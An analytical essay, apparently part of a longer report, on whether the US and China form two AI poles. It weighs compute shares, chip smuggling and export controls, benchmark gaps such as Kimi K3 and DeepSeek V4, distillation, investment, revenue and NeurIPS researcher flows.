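Trade records provide a separate check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Some of this gap has a legitimate explanation. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The figures also include ordinary servers, which American law doesn't restrict. Nanos and colleagues infer from prices that many of the servers are AI servers, because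 those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each.

They estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, over five times the capacity of Horinger's AI buildings, but this estimate relies on their firm's private data. The trade statistics still make it hard to argue that smuggling is negligible. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

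Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips was about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Counting those chips as China's would raise its share from just over 5 per cent to just over 8, and Epoch's full interval would put it between roughly 6 and 13 per cent. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled, but the United States would still have several times as much as China.

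Chinese companies also rent chips that never enter China. This has generally been legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, counting rented and smuggled chips as well as those it owns openly. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of what China uses. Together, these estimates are roughly consistent with the ownership count, since half of an eighth is about 6 per cent.

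A country that rents compute from its rival's customers has a weak claim to being a pole, because the rival can cut off its access. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a new rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027.

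Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large gap in US restrictions.

### The licensed H200s

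US-approved chip sales to China could have changed the balance faster than smuggling. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January. By the end of May it had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records described in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

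Very few H200s reached mainland China. In July an American official told Congress that exports of the chip had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing then began to admit some under case-by-case import licences. James reported that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by then.

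Chinese technology companies clearly wanted more of Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government was reluctant to depend on American technology. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and told companies to favour Chinese processors for answering users' requests. In 2025, China had also restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington lifted its ban on selling it.

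On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's product family to China and had no plans to resume. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, adds that Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

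Nanos and colleagues think the old arrangements are gone for good, because Congress is alarmed about smuggling and investors are avoiding anything connected with China.

China's import limits on the H200 complicate Amodei's argument that the number of poles depends on American export controls, because in 2026 they were tighter than America's export limits. By turning away chips that Chinese companies are desperate to buy, Beijing is accepting a smaller share of compute now in the hope of an independent supply later. It may also be leaving room for weaker foreign products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. That is twice as many chips as Huawei will make in 2026, though the orders may not all be delivered.

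### What Huawei can make

China's bid for independence in chips depends largely on Huawei, whose output is small. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's 2026 chips will have no more than 6 per cent of the total compute of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than double Huawei's output for the whole year.

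The tightest constraint is memory. An AI processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so the best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 production use slower memory instead of HBM. About 430,000 more depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, another 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

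Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese production of HBM is growing quickly, and the researchers forecast that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028. But they expect its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia an advantage of about a hundred times, so they conclude that Huawei could be making only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia that year if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

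These on-paper comparisons omit factors that favour each side. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's. But Huawei links 384 chips into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its newest chip may deliver as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a leading Nvidia chip. Memory bandwidth matters for tasks in which moving data takes longer than calculating. The forecast assumes that export controls on chipmaking machines hold and that China doesn't develop its own versions of the most advanced machines before 2030.

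A rough calculation suggests that China's share of the world's AI computing power is falling. At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents, and China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million of them, or about 5.5 per cent. Nvidia's 2026 output will add 23 million, and Google's processors perhaps 5 million more. Huawei's 880,000 and the 40,000 H200s that reached China would give it slightly over 4 per cent of the new total, not counting other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and graphics cards. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so admitting the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have kept the share above 5 per cent.

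## Tests of model capability

The United States has somewhere between seven and fifteen times as much compute as China, but its lead in tests of AI models is much smaller and varies from test to test. In May 2026 US government testers put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. In July an American analyst said that China had caught up.

### Votes and percentages

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese model in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464.

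On such a scale, a model rated *d* points higher than another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. With a 39-point lead, the American model should therefore win about 56 per cent of the votes, compared with 50 per cent if the two models were equal.

The 2.7 per cent figure is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464, but this percentage is not meaningful because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. With the same votes, adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent.

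Other percentages have the same problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. Both reports called their figure the lowest on record, so the figures may come from the same series. The downward trend is informative if the tests stayed the same, but the size of the gap isn't. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* uses another popular index, on which OpenAI's autumn model scores 53 points and the leading Chinese model of the summer scores 44, which is 17 per cent lower.

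### Gaps in months

Measuring the gap as a length of time avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero point. The usual method is to ask how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful tool for comparing the two countries' models because it puts hundreds of models on one scale. It combines many tests by estimating how hard each one is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best explains each model's results. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. As of the index's September 2026 edition, every model to set a new record had still come from an American company (OpenAI, Google or Anthropic).

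In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on this index and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, scored 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 7.4 points is about six months of progress.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before then, the frontier was rising by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. The same lag now means a gap of about 8 points.

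### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

The eight-month estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields. Two of the tests use unpublished questions, which matters because a model may have seen published ones, or close copies, during training. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

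| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 46% |

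In DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose, V4 appeared to be about two months behind the leading US models, but in CAISI's results it appeared to be about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Secrecy explains only part of the difference, since the widest gap in the table is on a public test. The difficulty of the tests also matters. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and it reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 14 times V4's on any task. On hard tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time, but on easy tasks that V4 solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can lead by at most three percentage points. A developer that reports mostly easy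 tests will therefore seem close to the frontier even if it hasn't cheated.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so its independence is open to question. But its estimate for V4 is consistent with Epoch's index, on which V4 scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. CAISI rated V4 the best Chinese model, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored higher on Epoch's index. Its score of 151.0 put it five to six and a half months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months was fair for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole.

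In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model similar overall to the six-months-older GPT-5.2, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, the unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.6.

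### Kimi K3

The best evidence for parity is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. It immediately ranked first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building what users see on a web page), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months.

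Others thought the results overstated the model's ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular tests in a way that made it perform somewhat worse elsewhere (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

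In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) examined the 35 tests that Moonshot had published. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four measured vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. None covered hacking, biology or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

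The same post measured K3's lag in two ways on each of two indexes. It looked up the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below K3. It also fitted a trend line to each country's best models and measured the time between the lines.

| Index | Matching K3 to American models by date | Distance between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
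| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Switching between the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes changes the estimate by three months or more, while changing the method changes it by only one or two. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight was on agentic tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. The index is therefore a decent guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Epoch's index relies less on hand-picked weights and accounts for how hard each test is.

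Trend lines give a longer lag because they average K3 with the weaker Chinese models that came before it. Averaging helps if K3 was a lucky outlier, but if K3 was the start of faster progress, the trend line will take a while to show it.

The scores in the post were preliminary, but Epoch's September edition supports the dates. K3 scored 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. Measured from the first American model that scored at least as high, the lag for Chinese record-holders in that edition was 7.5 months for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 in January, 5.2 months for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in May, and 4.4 months for K3. The uncertainty in each score corresponds to about two months either way, so the narrowing may be partly noise. Still, the scores up to July show no sign of the steadily growing lag that the case for a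 single pole predicts, even though China's share of compute was falling.

Hacking is a partial exception. The British and American testing institutes jointly tested K3 on a small set of hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it six and seven times. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average.

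The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### After the American releases of autumn 2026

By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). K3's 157 is not directly comparable with these scores, because Epoch recalculates every score as new results come in. When Lee analysed them in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By the October brief, they had 169 and 166.

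K3's gap in October can still be estimated roughly. If its score hadn't changed, K3 was about 12 points behind, or ten months at the usual rate. If its score had risen by three points, as Astra's did, K3 was about 9 points behind, or a little over seven months. In both cases the gap had widened since July, unless a newer Chinese model had overtaken K3 by October.

As of October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, matching the leading American models of six to seven months earlier, while Opus 5.5 and Astra scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

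In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. There were already signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation, and said that new limits on renting chips abroad could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, which it says matches much larger models. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute.

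Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. If a developer releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. Releasing once a year instead adds three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a launch. Other Chinese developers could release models in some of the intervals between Moonshot's, though Z.ai's difficulties suggest that they face the same constraints.

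### Models that outsiders can't test

Public rankings leave out models that developers have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners from 7 April. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only on 9 June. When K3 came out in mid-July, it was still well short of Mythos Preview, which had been available inside Anthropic for almost five months.

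What Anthropic had in private changes the estimate of how long China will take to reach the best American model of a given date. It does not change the usual backward-looking measure of the gap, because K3 was still as good as the American models of February and early March. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models should match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, whereas the backward-looking gap was only about six months.

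Public tests probably understate the American lead, since American developers have been more open about holding models back, usually out of concern that hackers could misuse them. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but outsiders know less about them.

### How much China owes to distillation

American officials and companies say Chinese developers have caught up largely by training on the outputs of American models. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic repeated this accusation in July while calling for tighter export controls.

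Chinese researchers have certainly distilled American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it. Chinese government documents encourage the practice, mainly as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to copy American models.

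Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese officials defended it as such when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments.

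K3's results are mixed evidence of Moonshot's engineering skill. K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding and matched it in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it, so this suggests real skill at Moonshot. But K3 did best on popular, visible tasks and worst on hard mathematics and hacking, which is roughly what one would expect from a developer that copied or practised for well-known tests.

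The American crackdown on distillation is a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on it than any single model. If they lose most of their access to American outputs and still stay five or six months behind, distillation was never essential. GLM-5.5's delay is early evidence that it was, but weak evidence, because it is only one model and the squeeze on compute began at almost the same time. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A country in that position could stay close to the leader for years without being able to overtake it.

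### The drop after second place

Kupchan's test of bipolarity also requires a clear gap between China and whoever comes third. Epoch's September data allow a comparison by developer.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
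| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 |

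The best model from a third country, Mistral Medium 3.5, is last in the table, unless Google's models count as partly British because its DeepMind laboratory is based in London. The Mistral model came out in late April 2026 with about the same score as OpenAI's o1, released 16 months earlier. A Chinese model had passed that level nine months before Mistral's release. By September, K3 was about 5 points behind the American leader, Fable 5, and Mistral was about 15 points behind K3. The margins of error for Fable 5 and K3 overlap slightly, while those for K3 and Mistral are far apart.

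On this evidence, capability drops clearly after second place, and no third country meets the standard of staying within a year of the frontier. Five Chinese developers scored above Mistral, so China's strength doesn't depend on one exceptional company. The main weakness of the comparison is that Mistral Medium 3.5 was the only third-country model from 2026 in Epoch's data. A better one could have gone untested, though it would have had to be much better to change the conclusion.

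The table also shows that the American lead depended heavily on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, Moonshot and Google would have been nearly tied for first place in the summer of 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had broken that near tie by October, but a national lead that depends on two or three firms can shrink or grow quickly as those firms do worse or better.

Counts of notable models, such as Segal's for 2024, are weaker evidence, although they put the countries in the same order. Of the 58 models released in 2026 that Epoch had scored by September, 35 were American, 22 were Chinese and one was French. These totals depend on which models someone thought worth listing, and they count a minor model the same as a record-breaking one. They also rise when a developer splits a product into versions. GPT-5.6 came in three versions and counts as three models, while Kimi K3 counts as one.

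## Records of investment, revenue and researchers

A frontier developer needs skilled researchers and money for chips. The United States has far more money to spend on AI than China does. The gap in researchers is much smaller, and many other countries have a sizeable share of them.

### Private investment

Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into those in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The American figure was 23 times the Chinese one and 83 per cent of the world total. The United Kingdom came third with $5.9 billion, and France, Canada, India and Germany each had about $4 billion. Europe as a whole had $20.9 billion, more than China.

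China had 4 per cent as much private investment as the United States, and the United Kingdom had almost half as much as China. These figures suggest a single pole.

The investment figures count only what companies raise from outside investors, mostly venture capital and private equity firms, and a few huge deals account for much of the total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year. The figures also assign investment to the country where the company is based, so Gulf sovereign wealth invested in an American developer counts as American.

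The 23-to-1 ratio is also recent. Growth rates in the same report imply a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024, and the ratio for 2013 to 2024 as a whole was about 4 to 1.

The count leaves out government-backed money, which plays a much larger part in China. The Chinese state sets up investment funds, called guidance funds, both to earn a return and to serve its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's 2025 total would cut the US–China ratio from 23:1 to 14:1. Spending has probably risen over time, but even adding three times the average would leave the US total eight times as large as China's. Western governments spent less. According to Stanford HAI, the American government committed about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and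 2024, and European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts.

The figure for Chinese private investment may include some state money. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. An investment by one of these funds can look private even when most of the money came from the state.

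Chinese state money goes disproportionately to hardware. *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), ifeng's Chinese summary of research by the consultancy Rhodium Group, puts state funds at about 25 per cent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47 per cent of direct investment in chips and servers. Rhodium expects any further increase in state support to go to chips rather than to the companies training frontier models.

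Chinese companies have also raised far more in 2026 than in 2025. Four leading developers (Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and stock-market listings. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more (Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). That is about as much as the total for all of China in 2025.

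American companies' fundraising grew as well. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised about $172 billion. The two figures come from different datasets, but that can't explain a more than tenfold gap.

### Capital spending

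Private investment figures also exclude what large companies spend from their own profits. This omission matters for China because two of its main developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, can pay for AI with income from shopping and advertising. Google can do the same.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, compared with roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. The ratio is about six to one, far below 23 to 1. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, and the six largest American hyperscalers to spend over $785 billion in 2026 (Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026)).

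Company accounts support these estimates. In the quarter ending in June 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made capital investments of about $19 billion, compared with $108 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft.

China accounts for a larger share of spending than of new compute. Its spending is about 15 per cent of the two countries' combined total in 2026, but Huawei's output for the year and the few H200s that reached mainland China make up only about 3 per cent of the compute that Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips will add worldwide. Part of the difference is compute that the chip count leaves out, including rented data centres abroad, smuggled chips and graphics cards. Land and construction are cheaper in China, but Chinese companies get much less computing power per dollar spent on chips, whether they buy slower domestic ones or pay unofficial prices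 for Nvidia's.

Companies in both countries are running short of cash to pay for AI. By Rhodium's figures, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. The equivalent surplus for five American hyperscalers fell from $191 billion to $14 billion.

The American companies covered the difference mainly by borrowing, raising a net $163 billion of debt in those six months. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, and haven't yet used the bond market in the same way. Moody's adds that American companies have higher share prices and a much deeper market for their bonds. But Chinese cloud companies have sizeable cash reserves, so they are not about to run out of money.

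Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably hold China back more than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). DeepSeek's founder has complained of the same problem: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*). If so, loosening the export controls would help China less than people on either side of that debate assume. But the two constraints are hard to separate, because a developer with too few chips also has less to sell.

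### Revenue

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The figures are annualised (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. Among the Chinese companies, ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

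Rhodium's total for China is almost the same, at $10.7 billion. The two estimates share several company figures, so they don't fully confirm each other. They also differ on DeepSeek, which Rhodium puts at $0.5 billion (China Money Network, *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue*, 2026).

Comparing six US companies with two Chinese ones does not compare the countries as a whole, because it leaves out AI revenue at Google and Microsoft in the US and at Tencent and Baidu in China. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, although both companies also use AI to sell advertising and cloud services.

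Lower prices account for part of the revenue gap. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), another Chinese article on the Rhodium report, estimates the cost of a standard task. The best Chinese models cost between $0.50 and $1, and most other Chinese models less than $0.50. High-end GPT models cost $1 to $2, and the top Claude models $2 to $4. Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese AI. If an American model costs four times as much per task as a Chinese one, a tenth of the revenue corresponds to two-fifths as many paid tasks.

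Most of that use is free. More than 200 million people use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao every day, but it earns less than a million yuan (under $150,000) a day. ByteDance's video app, Douyin, has about four times as many users and earns an estimated billion yuan a day from advertising.

Publishing weights also makes it hard to charge much. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access to it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between suppliers. By 15 September, 26 other companies were selling access to it there, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Use of the model had grown by 17 per cent, but Z.ai's share of that use had dropped from 88 per cent to 22. DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek models. Both examples come from *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, Zhang's (张) Chinese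 summary of Epoch AI's study.

Chinese developers attract many users but earn little from them, which weakens the loop of compute, users and revenue that Winter-Levy and Leicht describe. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Chinese revenue is growing quickly from this low base. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. Moonshot has also begun to charge for open weights. Under its Kimi K3 licence, companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate commercial agreement.

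### Where researchers train and where they work

Most studies of AI talent use papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, which accepts about a fifth of submissions. Analysts sample authors and look up where each earned a first degree, did graduate study and now works. The first degree is a rough guide to where someone comes from. MacroPolo, a China-focused research group, did this for 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Others later applied the method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

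| NeurIPS authors | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| Workplace, 2019 | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| First degree, 2025 | 12% | about 50% | about 38% |

In 2019 China had educated more top AI researchers than any other country, but most of them had left. *Global AI talent flows* (2021), a blog post quoting MacroPolo's findings, reports that 56 per cent of those educated in China went on to study, work and live in the United States. More than two-thirds of the top researchers working in America had earned their first degrees abroad.

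Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure of 70 per cent for the two countries' combined share of top researchers appears to come from the 2019 workplace shares in the table, which add up to exactly that. By 2022 only about two-fifths of top researchers worked in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). If the combined share was still 70 per cent, China's share must have risen to about 30 per cent, and the ratio of the US share to China's must have fallen from more than five to one to less than two to one.

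The 70 per cent figure is plausible, but it is several years old and depends on who counts as a top researcher. The United States does better when the definition is narrower. In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the United States was by far the leading workplace for roughly the top 2 per cent of researchers.

China has probably gained more ground since 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. The share was roughly a third in 2019, so it may now be above two-thirds. If so, more than a third of all NeurIPS authors would now work or study in China, since Chinese-educated researchers make up half of them.

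That estimate is rough and may overstate China's position. Nearly half of the Chinese researchers are still students, and a student who helped with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. NeurIPS papers also leave out researchers whose employers keep their work secret, which probably affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than most employers.

Where researchers work is a better guide to a state's present capability than where they trained. A Tsinghua University graduate at OpenAI uses American compute to improve an American model that the American government can regulate. Training matters more for the future, because it shows which country could replace its researchers if they stopped moving between countries. The United States is vulnerable by that standard. Researchers with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75 per cent of top talent at American institutions in 2022,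 up from 58 per cent in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts graduates of Chinese universities alone at 38 per cent.

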